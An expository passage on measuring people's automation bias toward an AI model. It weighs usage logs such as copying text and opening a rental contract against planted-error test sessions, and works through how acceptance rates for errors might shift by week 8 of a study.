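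Copying is also a flawed sign of automation bias. Anyone who pasted whole paragraphs from this chatbot also pasted its false statements, so copying was almost automatically linked to the score. With an assistant that is right 98% of the time, pasting whole paragraphs may be an efficient way to work. If people in a 12-week study copy more each week, they are relying on the assistant more, but they may not be accepting a larger share of its errors.

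Logs therefore can't replace planted errors between test sessions, but they can show when another test would be worthwhile. To learn what a sign in the logs means for her own task, the experimenter first has to record the same behaviour during a test session. Suppose that in the first rental session people open the contract for 90% of the planted errors. They accept 40% of the errors when they open it and 60% when they don't, which gives the overall rate of 42%. If by week 8 they open it for only 40% of recommendations, and those two acceptance rates still hold, they would be expected to accept 52% of errors (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60).

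This forecast assumes that the link between opening the contract and catching errors is the same at week 8. Experienced users may have learned which answers need checking, and could open the contract less often without accepting more errors. Or they may open it out of habit and barely read it. An extra session with planted errors would show whether the link had changed. If the experimenter used the log to trigger warnings, as Chang Liu and colleagues propose, people might start opening the contract just to avoid them, and she would have to measure the link again.
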